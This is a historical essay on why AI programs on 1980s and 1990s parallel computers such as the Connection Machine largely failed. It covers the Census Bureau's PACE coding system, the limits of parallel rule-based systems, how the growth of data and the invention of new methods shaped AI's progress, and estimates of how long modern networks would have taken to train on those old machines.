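Most AI projects on the parallel machines may have failed because they had too few examples to learn from. The best evidence comes from a program that succeeded on a Connection Machine. Around 1990, researchers at Thinking Machines and the US Census Bureau wrote PACE (Parallel Automated Coding Expert), which classified people's written descriptions of their jobs. PACE took four person-months to build and handled about 60 percent of the answers as accurately as a clerk. The Bureau's own expert system, which relied on phrases and rules drawn from human experts, took 192 person-months and handled 47 percent. Unlike most AI programs of the time, PACE had a set of 132,247 answers that people had already classified.

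### How PACE matched answers

For the 1990 census, the Census Bureau had to sort an estimated 22 million answers into 232 industries and 504 occupations, which would have cost about $15 million to do by hand. *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (Creecy and Masand, 1992) describes how a system called PACE did this using memory-based reasoning, a method Stanfill and Waltz had introduced in 1986. PACE copied the codes of the closest stored answers, so nobody had to write rules about industries or jobs.

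In measuring how close two examples were, PACE gave more weight to shared words that pointed more strongly to a category, so "computer" counted for more than "the". Of the stored examples containing "weaver", 84 percent were cloth weavers, so a cloth weaver's example scored 0.84 for sharing that word, and one from a rarer weaving trade scored 0.07 or less. The team kept singular and plural forms separate because the data showed that they pointed to categories with different strength. "Attorneys" pointed to the legal services industry 98 percent of the time, but "attorney" only 68 percent.

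PACE also weighted pairs of words. An answer with "shop" in the industry field belonged to general machinery 24 percent of the time, and one with "machinist" in the occupation field 29 percent. When both appeared, the figure was 93 percent. To combine these weights for an industry code, the program calculated:

nearness = 1 − (1 − *w*₁)(1 − *w*₂)(1 − *w*₃)…

A stored example that shares both words, and therefore the pair, gets a score of 1 − 0.76 × 0.71 × 0.07, or 0.96. Without the pair, the score would be only 0.46. The formula treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, which they are not, so the score is useful for ranking examples but is not a true probability.

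A simpler method worked best for occupations. PACE used single words and let the 12 closest examples vote on the code. In one test on a painter's answer, the closest match was "Apprentice Carpenter Painter", from the category for apprentice carpenters. But seven of the 15 closest examples were construction painters, with a combined score of 261 against 45, so the vote gave the right code.

PACE then calculated a confidence value for its answer, *A*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* was the best category's score and *B* the runner-up's. This value falls towards one half when the two scores are close. Each category had its own confidence threshold, and answers below it went to a clerk.

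The team used a CM-2 with 8,192 processors, each holding 16 examples. The machine broadcast the words of a new answer one at a time, and every processor added to the scores of its matching examples at the same time. It classified ten answers a second, so classifying all 22 million would have taken about 25 days.

### What the percentages measure

The published figures for PACE differ. Waltz reported the first results in *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's* (1991), and Creecy and Masand published their journal article in 1992. Hiroaki Kitano, who had worked on speech translation with the SNAP machine, cited PACE in *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications* (1993).

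| Source | Industry | Occupation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, Waltz | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| PACE, Creecy and Masand | 63% | 57% | 60% |
| PACE, Kitano | 83% | 57% | 70% |
| Expert system, all three | 57% | 37% | 47% |

These percentages measure coverage, the share of answers that a program could code without exceeding the error rate of human clerks. The error limit for industries was 11 percent in Waltz's text and 10 percent in the 1992 article. A stricter limit sends more answers to clerks, which probably explains why coverage fell from 67 to 63 percent. The limit for occupations stayed at 14 percent, so the rise from 53 to 57 percent probably came from improvements to the program. Kitano's 83 is almost certainly a misprint for 63. He also called the figures "accuracy", which wrongly implies that PACE miscoded 43 percent of occupations. Waltz's text gives 61 percent overall, although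 his two figures average 60.

Gillman and Appel raised a more serious doubt in a later review, *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau* (1994). They rated PACE the best system tested so far, but the Bureau had never managed to verify its results independently. PACE's stored examples and test cases came from the same 1980 sample, which tends to inflate a program's score. Another company's matching program coded 52 to 53 percent of industries when its examples and test cases were two halves of one survey file, but only 42 percent on a separate sample.

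If PACE lost as much, its coverage would fall to about 50 percent, barely ahead of the expert system. The expert system achieved its 57 and 37 percent in the actual 1990 census, with error rates of 6.2 and 11.8 percent. Appel helped build the expert system, so he was not a neutral judge, but PACE's lead in coverage is still uncertain. Its lead in development time, 4 person-months compared with 192, is much less doubtful.

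It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the Connection Machine. Gillman and Appel tested a neural network from a small company that wrote software for personal computers. Trained on the same 1980 sample, it matched the expert system's coverage of about 48 percent on a separate sample, though with more errors. But Creecy's earlier statistical program, which used the same examples on a serial computer, did worse than the expert system and could not handle pairs of words. A CM-2 with 32,000 processors could calculate the weights of all 4.5 million words and pairs in under ten minutes, which let the team test many versions. Once the weights were calculated, a finished PACE might have run on an ordinary computer, since text search programs on serial computers usually rely on an index prepared in advance.

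The Census Bureau eventually switched to learning from examples. Until 2012, clerks reviewed every job description in its yearly American Community Survey. That year it introduced a statistical program that learned from the clerks' past decisions. *Creating an Automated Industry and Occupation Coding* (2014) gives the program's expected coverage as 56 percent for industry and 43 percent for occupation. In late 2025 the Bureau replaced it with a language model that also learned from answers clerks had coded by hand. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model covers 70 percent for industry and 68 percent for occupation, with about 6 percent errors.

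### Why stored examples can beat rules

Waltz thought PACE would be only the first of many such successes, because of Zipf's law. In many collections, the second most common kind of case turns up half as often as the most common, the hundredth turns up one-hundredth as often, and so on. Waltz said that word frequencies, diseases, city sizes and machine faults all follow this pattern. A few rules can cover the common cases, but there are so many kinds of rare case that covering them could take almost as many rules as there are cases.

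Suppose 50,000 kinds of case follow Zipf's law exactly, and each rule handles one kind, starting with the most common. The share of cases that *k* rules cover is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, divided by the same sum up to 1/50,000. The first 100 rules cover 46 percent of cases, the first 1,000 cover 66 percent and the first 10,000 cover 86 percent, so each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds about 20 percentage points. An early prototype with a few hundred rules can therefore look promising even when finishing the system is impractical.

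Stored examples follow the same curve, because a small collection contains few rare cases. When Creecy and Masand increased PACE's store from 10 to 100 percent of the 132,000 examples, the share of industries it coded correctly rose by 12 points, or 3 to 4 points per doubling. Examples are easier to add than rules, because a clerk can classify another answer without thinking about the rest, while an expert who adds a rule has to consider how it affects the others. The Bureau's experts were often surprised that the phrases and rules they added made little difference or made the expert system worse.

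In two large test samples, about 200,000 answers in all, Gillman and Appel also found that the expert system used only 51 percent of its 20,593 industry phrases and 43 percent of its 30,359 occupation phrases. The phrases came from the clerks' manuals, and respondents worded their answers differently.

### Computing, data and modelling together

Kitano generalised from results like PACE's. He argued that intelligent systems needed massive computing power, massive data and a suitable model of the problem, and that a system with a poor model would give poor results however much computing power and data it had. This explanation of progress in AI became common only in the 2010s.

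He gave different examples for each of the three factors. For computing, he cited the chess machine Deep Thought, because the strength of chess programs had risen almost in step with their speed. For data, he cited PACE and a Japanese translation program that worked from stored examples. The translation program handled a notoriously ambiguous type of phrase correctly 89 percent of the time, against 40 to 50 percent for traditional systems. For modelling, he cited the speech recogniser SPHINX, which improved as its model of speech became more detailed. None of the examples tests all three factors at once, so they support his conclusion but do not prove it.

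Kitano also predicted that the combination would produce master-level programs for Go and for shogi, the Japanese form of chess, partly because human masters memorise past games. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat one of the world's best Go players. Kitano was right about the combination, but AlphaGo stored what it learned in the weights of neural networks and did not look up old games.

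### How much data there was

Text collections grew quickly while Thinking Machines was in business. Church and Mercer recalled in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (1993) that ten years earlier, researchers had thought the Brown Corpus, a million words of American English, was large. By 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions of words, and some had billions. Speech and image collections were much smaller because someone had to record or scan each item and usually label it.

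| Collection | Date | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus | 1960s | 1 million words | Linguists |
| Census sample used by PACE | 1986 | 132,247 answers | Clerks and experts |
| DARPA Resource Management speech | 1988 | about 21,000 sentences | Speakers read from a script |
| Postal digits used by Yann LeCun | 1989 | 9,298 images | People reading the digits |
| TIMIT speech | 1990 | 6,300 sentences | Script, then phoneticians |
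| Banko and Brill's text | 2001 | 1 billion words | The text itself |
| Google's word counts | 2006 | 1 trillion words | None needed |
| ImageNet, contest version | 2012 | 1.2 million training images | Online workers |

Researchers used new data as soon as they could get it. Church and Mercer report that every paper with speech recognition results at the field's main conference in 1988 used the Resource Management recordings, although abstracts were due only a few months after the recordings came out. Even a little data could replace a lot of expert work. In the 1970s an IBM speech recogniser with hand-tuned settings got 35 percent of its test sentences right. The recogniser got 77 percent right when the team based the settings on 200 recorded sentences instead, and 83 percent with 1,070 sentences.

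For text, habit also kept training sets small. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, found that researchers still trained most language programs on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. They tested several learning methods, including a memory-based one, on choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. They suggested that researchers might do better to spend money collecting text than improving their methods.

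*A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002) reports that even a billion words of text did not give a stable estimate of how common some words were. One likely reason is that words come in bursts. Church and Mercer split the Brown Corpus into ten equal parts and found that "Kennedy" appeared 58 times in the first, 57 in the second and never in the last three. More text of the same kind does not make the estimate stable if the new text is about other subjects.

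In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued, much like Waltz, that simple methods with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less. They drew partly on Google's trillion-word data set, which came from public web pages, as Norvig explains in *Natural Language Corpus Data*. They also argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than other language tasks because people already produced transcripts and translations for their own purposes, and these could serve as training examples.

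### Would faster machines have led people to collect more?

The obvious objection to calling PACE a success is that its examples were expensive to make. Three clerks coded each answer and experts reviewed the codes, but the 4 person-months for PACE and the 192 for the expert system both exclude this work. At the census's cost of about 68 cents an answer, the clerks' coding alone would have come to some $270,000. Counting the examples, PACE therefore did not take 48 times less labour than the expert system. But the expense also supports the view that data was missing, because the Bureau paid for the examples only to test the expert system, and few other organisations had both a reason to label so many cases and the staff to do it.

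Creecy and Masand estimated that the CM-2 could have used up to about 80 million records of 100 bytes each, some 600 times as many as they had for PACE. A shortage of examples limited memory-based reasoning on this machine more than a shortage of processors did.

Faster computers might have encouraged people to label more data. Church and Mercer suggest that university researchers in the 1970s may have turned to hand-written rules because they could not afford methods that needed so much data and computing. Cheaper computing brought these methods to universities, and organisations began to collect and share recordings and text for them. *The state of the art in corpus linguistics* describes text collections growing exponentially as computers became more powerful.

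The largest later collections, however, came from cheap computers in ordinary homes and offices. Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton University published ImageNet in 2009 with 3.2 million images found on the web, and paid thousands of people through Amazon's online labour market to check the labels. Neither the photographs nor that market existed in 1990, and a faster Connection Machine would not have created them. The group also built ImageNet before anyone had shown that neural networks could make good use of it, so the need to supply fast machines with data did not prompt the work.

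Data and computing power grew together largely because both depended on a mass market. From the Brown Corpus to Google's collection, the size of a large text data set grew a millionfold, which is also how much more computing power Dean said neural networks had needed. A forecaster in 1990 who tracked only computing power could still have got the timing about right. The same method would give dates that are too early in any field where computers get faster but nobody has a reason to produce training examples.

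## The view that the ideas were missing

More examples help only a program that can learn from them, and few AI programs on the parallel machines could. Some people therefore think no hardware would have been enough in the 1980s, because nobody knew what program to run. McCarthy had argued much the same in his 1976 reply to Moravec, and some of the Connection Machine's builders later came close to agreeing.

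*Thinking Machines Corporation*, a history written by students, reports that Hillis conceded he had been "personally naive about how difficult common sense reasoning was", and that Waltz called AI "a speculative bubble". It concludes that the old problems of AI needed new algorithms as well as new machines. Minsky told the students that most researchers did not see why commonsense reasoning mattered, so few people were working on the problem Hillis had designed the machine for.

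These are recollections, and Waltz's phrase fits AI funding as well as the science. While the company was still in business, Hillis blamed the hardware. In *What Is Massively Parallel Computing, and Why Is It Important?* (1992), he described a household robot that could iron, tune a piano and walk the dog. He thought engineers could already build its body, and wrote that "The real problem is computation". He also wanted a large database of commonsense knowledge, kept on a central computer that would hold the "accumulated wisdom" of a hundred thousand robots. He did not explain how the robots would acquire that wisdom, and nobody knew how to program them to do so.

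### Why rule-based programs gave processors little to do

Better evidence comes from measurements of rule-based programs, the most commercially successful kind of AI in the 1980s. Such a program, also called a production system, holds a list of facts and a list of if-then rules. It repeatedly finds every rule whose conditions fit the current facts, selects one, and carries out its action, which adds, changes or removes a few facts. The first step, matching, takes about 90 percent of the time and looks ideal for a massively parallel machine, because every rule could have its own processor.

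Anoop Gupta of Carnegie Mellon University studied how much parallel machines could speed up rule-based programs. He worked with Allen Newell and with Charles Forgy, who had developed OPS5, a widely used language for such programs. People had expected speed-ups of 100 to 1,000 times, according to the abstract of a talk by Gupta in Gerlach's *Seminar* (1986). Gupta, Forgy and colleagues found speed-ups of less than ten times in *Parallel Algorithms and Architectures for Rule-Based Systems* (1986).

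R1, a program with about 2,000 rules that configured customers' orders for Vax computers, helps explain why. Each cycle changes a few facts, and those changes matter to only about 30 to 50 rules. Forgy's matching method, called Rete, keeps the results of earlier cycles, so even a serial computer skips the other rules. If each rule had its own processor, at least 1,950 of the 2,000 would do no useful work in each cycle.

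The rules that do need checking take very different amounts of work. Suppose a change affects 30 rules, of which 29 take one millisecond to check and one takes five. A single processor needs 34 milliseconds. Thirty processors need five, because they all wait for the slowest, so they are 6.8 times as fast. The waiting processors have little else to do, since the system must choose which rule to apply before the next changes arrive.

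Gupta's remedy was to cut the matching into tasks of 50 to 100 instructions, so that several processors could share the work of one slow rule. He proposed using 32 to 64 fast processors with a common memory, and in his simulations this ran 5 to 27 times faster than the best serial program. In *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor* (1988), Gupta, Tambe and colleagues tried the approach on a real machine with 16 processors. On one program, matching ran 12.4 times faster with 13 processes, close to the ideal of 13. If the remaining tenth of the work had stayed serial, the whole program would have run 5.8 times faster by Amdahl's formula, although the team overlapped some of that work with the matching. Their serial program was itself 10 to 20 times faster than the usual Lisp version, so better programming on one processor had gained about as much as parallel hardware.

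Other studies support the tenfold figure. *Parallelism profiling of an Ops5 production system interpreter* reports speed-ups of up to eightfold, ignoring communication overhead. Lau and Yan (1991) surveyed the field for NASA, which wanted faster expert systems for its spacecraft. Their *Parallel Processing and Expert Systems* reports speed-ups below tenfold in many cases. According to Gupta's abstract, the number of affected rules depends mainly on the program's author and the nature of the problem, so a hardware designer could do little to change it.

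### DADO and NON-VON

Two groups at Columbia University had already designed massively parallel machines that could run these programs. Salvatore Stolfo's DADO connected its processors in a tree. The top of the tree selected the rule to apply, a middle layer held the rules, and the branches below held the facts. Stolfo's group had 15 processors working in April 1983 and planned a full-scale machine with about a hundred thousand. Stolfo (1987) described a working version with 1,023 processors in *Initial performance of the DADO2 prototype*.

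In March 1984 Gupta concluded that DADO would run OPS5 programs not much faster than a conventional computer. By his count, one way of running R1 on it would need more than 200,000 processors, including 100 for each rule to hold facts. Stolfo (1984), in *A Note on Implementing OPS5 Production Systems on DADO*, answered that 1,023 would be enough. He divided the rules into 32 groups of about 62, so that usually only one rule in each group would need checking at a time. He projected 85 cycles a second, against Gupta's 11 for the same method, but admitted that he would be "delighted" to reach 10 with the software he had. Stolfo's layout is a sensible correction, but it depends on Gupta's main finding, since it has 32 groups because only about 30 rules need work in each cycle.

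Stolfo argued more convincingly that R1 did one thing at a time because people had written it for serial computers. It finished configuring the processor before it started on the memory, although partial results from the first job could have let the second begin. When his group added a few parallel commands to two small OPS5 programs, the programs needed a sixth to a tenth as many cycles. *More Rules May Mean Faster Parallel Execution* (1985) describes another technique, copying a rule several times and restricting each copy to part of the data so that several processors can share the matching.

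These results suggest that the tenfold limit came partly from the way people wrote rule-based programs. But someone still had to come up with the idea for a new way of writing them. Seven years after Stolfo's reply, Lau and Yan reported that most of DADO's processors had been idle most of the time, and listed the machine as "not used".

NON-VON, the other Columbia machine, was meant for symbolic programs in general. Hillyer and Shaw (1984), in *Execution of OPS5 Production Systems on a Massively Parallel Machine*, analysed a version with about 16,000 tiny processors, each with 64 bytes of memory, controlled by 32 larger ones. They predicted more than 850 rule firings a second, compared with 1 to 12 on a Vax of similar cost. The prediction for Gupta's design, which had at most 64 ordinary processors, was about 3,800 firings a second. Neither prediction comes from a complete machine, and the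 largest NON-VON running in early 1985 had 63 small processors. But the comparison suggests that a few dozen fast processors would have suited these programs better than thousands of weak ones.

Some rule-based programs did better. Boulanger (1986), in *Parallelism in the Execution of a Routine Knowledge Rule System*, reported substantial speed-ups for simpler rules on a parallel computer called the Butterfly. Blelloch (1986), in *CIS*, described a system on the Connection Machine that turned the rules into a fixed network of simple devices and could respond to a user in real time with up to 100,000 rules, fifty times as many as R1 had. Programs of this kind were now fast enough, and the difficulty was finding 100,000 useful rules.

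### What researchers thought was missing

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, has essays by founders, critics and younger researchers who disagreed about what AI had achieved and what it needed next. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote that Newell believed rules like those in a production system could express all knowledge. Neural network researchers thought they were further from the goal, but were just as confident that their mechanism was universal. Papert thought both sides were making the same mistake. He pointed out that knowing how life began does not tell a biologist what a tiger looks like, and that knowing how a few simulated neurons behave does not explain how a person thinks.

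The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought the symbolic approach had failed because everyday understanding does not consist of facts and rules. They wanted neural networks to be tried but suspected that these might fail too, since a network might not generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took charge of DARPA's computing research in 1987, wrote about what AI could learn from neuroscience. He had little regard for expert systems and cut DARPA's spending on AI.

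The two contributors from Thinking Machines also looked beyond hardware. Waltz expected that AI would need both ideas and machines quite different from those it was using, with more emphasis on memory and less on search. Hillis was attracted by the possibility that intelligence might emerge from many simple parts working together, because people could then build it without first understanding it. This proved a fairly good description of modern neural networks, whose designers often cannot explain how a trained network reaches its answers. But in 1988 the idea did not specify which parts to connect or how to train them.

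James Geller, a computer scientist who had programmed Connection Machines for years, took a middle position about a decade later. His *AI Progress, Massive Parallelism and Humility* compared a 1963 collection of AI papers with a 1995 conference. By 1995 computers had thousands of times more memory, but the papers on understanding language still described much the same difficulties. The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against the computing-power explanation than it seems, because on Moravec's figures the power available to a typical AI program had only started to grow around 1990.

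Geller's own research is a clearer case of missing ideas. He wanted a computer to answer questions such as whether a cheetah is an animal without following a chain of links. Each concept had a pair of numbers marking a range, and a cheetah counted as an animal because its range, 7 to 7, fell within the range for animals, 3 to 9. Adding a concept could mean changing thousands of these numbers, which a Connection Machine could do in a single step. Geller's group quickly solved the case where each concept had only one parent. The case where concepts could have several parents took five years and a doctoral dissertation, even though the group had machines with tens of thousands of processors.

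Geller still concluded that massive parallelism "might be helpful". He thought modelling effortless human reasoning would take at least a million processors, paid for by governments, and refused to promise that it would work.

### The methods that came later

Hooker points out that most parts of a neural network existed by 1990. But networks with many layers trained badly until researchers found several more parts, and the main ones came well after the parallel machines were gone.

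| Method | Year | What it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled starting weights | 2010 | Signals that faded or grew too large from layer to layer |
| Rectifier units | 2010–2011 | Corrections that shrank on their way back through the layers |
| Attention | 2014 | Translation networks that had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Very deep networks that learned worse than shallower ones |
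| Transformer | 2017 | Language networks that had to process words one after another |

Backpropagation multiplies each correction by the slope of a unit's curve at every layer. The S-shaped curve that most researchers used in the 1980s has a slope of at most 0.25, so over ten layers the slopes alone shrink a correction at least a millionfold, and the early layers hardly learn. Large weights can offset this, but they tend to push units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A rectifier outputs its total when the total is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 whenever it is active.

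Starting weights cause a related problem. Suppose a unit multiplies 100 signals by random weights and adds up the results, and the signals and weights all have a typical size of 1. The total is typically about 10, which is far along the flat part of the S-shaped curve. If the weights have a typical size of 0.1 instead, the total is typically about 1. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, published a rule that sets the size of the starting weights from the number of connections.

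Even with these improvements, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2015 that a network of 56 layers did worse than one of 20, including on the training examples. They introduced shortcuts that added the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. Layers with nothing useful to contribute could then pass the signal on unchanged, and the team trained a network of 152 layers.

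Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced for translation, lets a network draw on every word of the original sentence and compute how much weight to give each one. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, built the transformer almost entirely from attention. It could process all the words of a training passage at once, while earlier language networks had to finish one word before starting the next.

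People who blame a lack of computing power reply that researchers found these methods because they finally had enough power to experiment. The history of the rectifier supports this. Kunihiko Fukushima used the same function in a network for vision in 1969, but its value for training deep networks became clear only when researchers could train such networks and compare the results. Kaiming He's team had to train both the 20-layer and the 56-layer network to discover the problem they solved. The smaller of the two main transformers in the 2017 paper took about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train. The CM-5 at Los Alamos, running at its TOP500 speed, would have needed nearly two years for that run, and Vaswani's team compared many variants.

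Some ideas needed much less computing power. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, worked out why the corrections made during training vanish in deep networks. In 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network whose memory cells carry a signal forward by addition, much as residual connections do. They did this work on the ordinary computers of the time, although their network became widely used only after GPUs made it practical to train large versions.

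The dates in the table fit the reply, since Dean thought computers became powerful enough for neural networks in about 2008 and these methods followed over the next nine years. But the field also gained money, people and data in those years, and researchers still disagree about how strongly computing power speeds up the discovery of methods.

The reply is weaker for symbolic AI because, on Sutton's argument, its programs could not use extra computing power to become more capable. Blelloch and Geller each had thousands of processors to experiment with, but neither's work led to a program that understood language or reasoned with common sense.

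## What the old machines could have done with today's methods

Suppose the owner of a parallel machine in 1989 or 1993 had known every method that researchers know today. If the machine could have trained a useful modern network within months, a shortage of computing power cannot be the whole reason nobody did it. Better methods alone would not have been enough if training would have taken centuries. Estimating the training time taklittle more than dividing the compute required by the machine's speed, although the speed figures need some care.

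### Image recognition on a Connection Machine

A natural target is AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky's team won the 2012 image contest. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. TOP500's *CM-5/1024* gives 59.7 gigaflop/s for the Los Alamos machine, so the training would have taken:

4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 5.97 × 10^10 FLOP/s = 7.9 million seconds, or 91 days

The published speeds of the 1980s machines are in weight updates per second and have to be converted to FLOP/s. For each weight, training takes two operations to carry the signal forward, two to carry the error back, and two to calculate the correction and add it, or 6 FLOP in all. Witbrock and Zagha counted only 4.23 for NETtalk, because most of its weights are attached to the input layer and the error doesn't have to be carried back past them. In a network with many layers, the count is close to 6. At 6 FLOP per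 weight, the CM-2's 40 million weight updates a second come to about 0.24 gigaflop/s.

AlexNet is convolutional and reuses its weights across the image, so training it takes about a dozen times more arithmetic than its 60 million weights multiplied by the number of images shown (1.2 million images, about 90 times each). Dividing that product by 40 million per second gives five years, which is therefore far too short.

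| Machine and program | Speed (gigaflop/s) | AlexNet as trained in 2012 | Same accuracy with 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-1, full machine, estimated | 0.08 | 190 years | 4 years |
| CM-2, Zhang and colleagues' program | 0.24 | 62 years | 17 months |
| CM-2, Singer's program, estimated | 2.4 to 3.9 | 4 to 6 years | 1 to 2 months |
| GF11, 356 processors | 3.8 | 4 years | 1 month |
| CM-5, 1,024 processors, benchmark speed | 59.7 | 91 days | 2 days |

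The last column uses a result from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that by 2019 researchers could reach AlexNet's accuracy on the same images with 44 times fewer FLOP, and that the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The saving in time was probably smaller, because the newer networks fetch more numbers from memory for each operation. Even so, IBM may have had enough arithmetic capacity in 1989 to reach AlexNet-level recognition with the methods of 2019.

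### Memory and discs

A machine needs enough memory to train a network, however fast its arithmetic. AlexNet's weights take 240 megabytes at 32 bits each. Training also has to store the corrections to the weights and a running average of earlier corrections, for a total of about 720 megabytes. The CM-2 with 64K bits per processor had 512 megabytes, enough for the weights but not for training in this way. Zhang and colleagues also mention a version with 256K bits per processor, or 2 gigabytes in all, which would have been enough.

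Their speed was measured on a network of 65,536 weights, so small that a full machine could hold 32 separate sets of weights. AlexNet is about 900 times larger, and a programmer would have had to lay it out differently, which might have slowed it somewhat.

Memory was a worse problem for GF11. Each processor kept its own copy of the whole network and could use at most a third of its memory for weights, which limited the network to about 175,000 weights. AlexNet has roughly 350 times as many. The machine's combined memory of 1.14 gigabytes could have held one copy of AlexNet spread across the processors, but they would then have had to exchange signals constantly, which Witbrock and Zagha had designed their program to avoid. The four-year estimate is therefore a best case.

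The CM-5 had plenty of memory for AlexNet. TOP500 lists its benchmark problem as 52,224 equations in as many unknowns. Storing the coefficients takes about 22 gigabytes in the usual 64-bit numbers, thirty times what AlexNet needs.

Storing the training images would have been a bigger difficulty. Uncompressed, at 256 by 256 points in three colours, 1.2 million images take about 236 gigabytes. One unit of the CM-2's disc system held at most 10 gigabytes, so the images would have filled 24 units. GF11's whole disc system held 4.5 gigabytes. The owner would have had to buy more discs or compress the images. JPEG, an image compression standard from 1992, typically shrinks photographs about tenfold. Reading the images fast enough would have been easy, since a 91-day run reads about 14 images, or less than 3 megabytes, a second, and GF11's designers expected its discs to deliver 80 megabytes a second.

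### What the benchmark speeds hide

The CM-5's 59.7 gigaflop/s comes from Linpack, a test that solves one large set of equations. On a set of 24,064 equations, a little under half the size, the machine ran at half that speed. AlexNet's largest table of weights is much smaller, at 9,216 by 4,096. Processing many images at once would recover some of the lost speed, but if training ran at a quarter of the benchmark rate, it would take about a year instead of 91 days.

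GF11's record is more encouraging. On a real neural network it reached 3.8 gigaflop/s out of a peak of 7.1, a slightly larger fraction than the CM-5 reached on Linpack. But at the lower speed that Witbrock and Zagha estimated for frequent weight changes, training AlexNet would take about twenty years instead of four. A convolutional network like AlexNet would slow down less than that, because it does more arithmetic between weight changes.

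Hardware faults were another problem. When Witbrock and Zagha timed their program, more than a third of GF11's processors were unusable and the disc system was not running. They had the machine check each weight change and replace absurd values with zero, because one faulty processor could otherwise produce huge weights that stopped the network learning. Anyone planning a run of several months would have needed similar protection and would have had to save the weights regularly.

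Even the estimates Epoch AI labels "Confident" are accurate only to within a factor of three, which would put the CM-5 run anywhere between 30 and 270 days. Epoch AI's figure also covers only the final run. Krizhevsky's GPUs needed less than a week for each attempt, so his team could try a variation and see the result a few days later. On the CM-5, a hundred attempts at 91 days each would take about 25 years.

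### Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network

This calculation assumes the owner already had today's methods and data, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, measured their contributions for a real network of the period, the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 on images from American postal codes. It had 9,760 weights. Training it on 7,291 small grey images, each shown 23 times, took three days on a Sun workstation. It then misread 5 percent of 2,007 test images.

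Karpathy rebuilt the network in modern software. The original images seem to be lost, so he substituted shrunken digits from MNIST, a later public collection. He also guessed some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and got 4.09 percent of the test images wrong. He then added newer methods one after another, and separately tried more data.

| Network | Training images | Test error |
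|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| + modern measure of error | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's steps | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| + images shifted by up to one point, more passes | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and rectifiers, more passes | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods, more passes | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All the newer methods | 50,000 | 1.25% |

The newer methods removed about 60 percent of the errors with no new data, while training the old methods on seven times as many images removed a third. But much of the newer methods' gain came from making up for a shortage of data. Most of the improvement came from shifting the images and from dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Both help a network learn from too few examples. Together with the rectifiers and longer training, they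 account for 2.0 of the 2.5 percentage points gained. Karpathy also judged every change on the same 2,007 test images, which probably makes the newer methods look slightly better than they are.

The improvements also needed more computing. Karpathy estimated that the newer methods would have lengthened the 1989 training from three days to almost twelve. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, the network saw about 30 times as many examples as the original, which would have taken nearly three months on the Sun. He did not train a larger network, but thought that in 1989 he would soon have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

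A massively parallel machine would not have helped much with the network as LeCun designed it. Karpathy's copy ran more slowly on an A100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, than on the laptop. The network was too small, and its weights changed after every image, so there was little for thousands of processors to do at once. To use them, LeCun would have had to enlarge the network or pool the corrections from many images.

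### Language models

Language models needed far more computing. The next table divides Epoch AI's training figures by the CM-5's benchmark speed.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the CM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader | 1989 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 25 seconds |
| TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 5 minutes |
| University of Montreal's neural language model | 2000 | 6.3 × 10^15 | 29 hours |
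| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 91 days |
| DQN, which learned Atari video games | 2013 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 13 hours |
| Translation network with attention | 2014 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 10 months |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 10 years |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1,000 years |

GPT-2 was the OpenAI model whose fluent text first brought large language models wide attention. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates of its training compute, from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At those figures, training it on the CM-5 would have taken between 100 and 1,300 years. The lowest estimate wrongly assumes that OpenAI went through the text only once.

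Newer methods shorten this a great deal. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that eight H100s, Nvidia chips built for data centres, can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours for about $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. Mintlify lists a later version of the program that takes 2.76 hours. An H100 does at most about 10^15 FLOP/s at the reduced precision common in training, so the 3.04-hour run used no more than 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The CM-5 would have needed up to 47 years for that run, which is far less than a thousand years but still longer than any laboratory would have waited.

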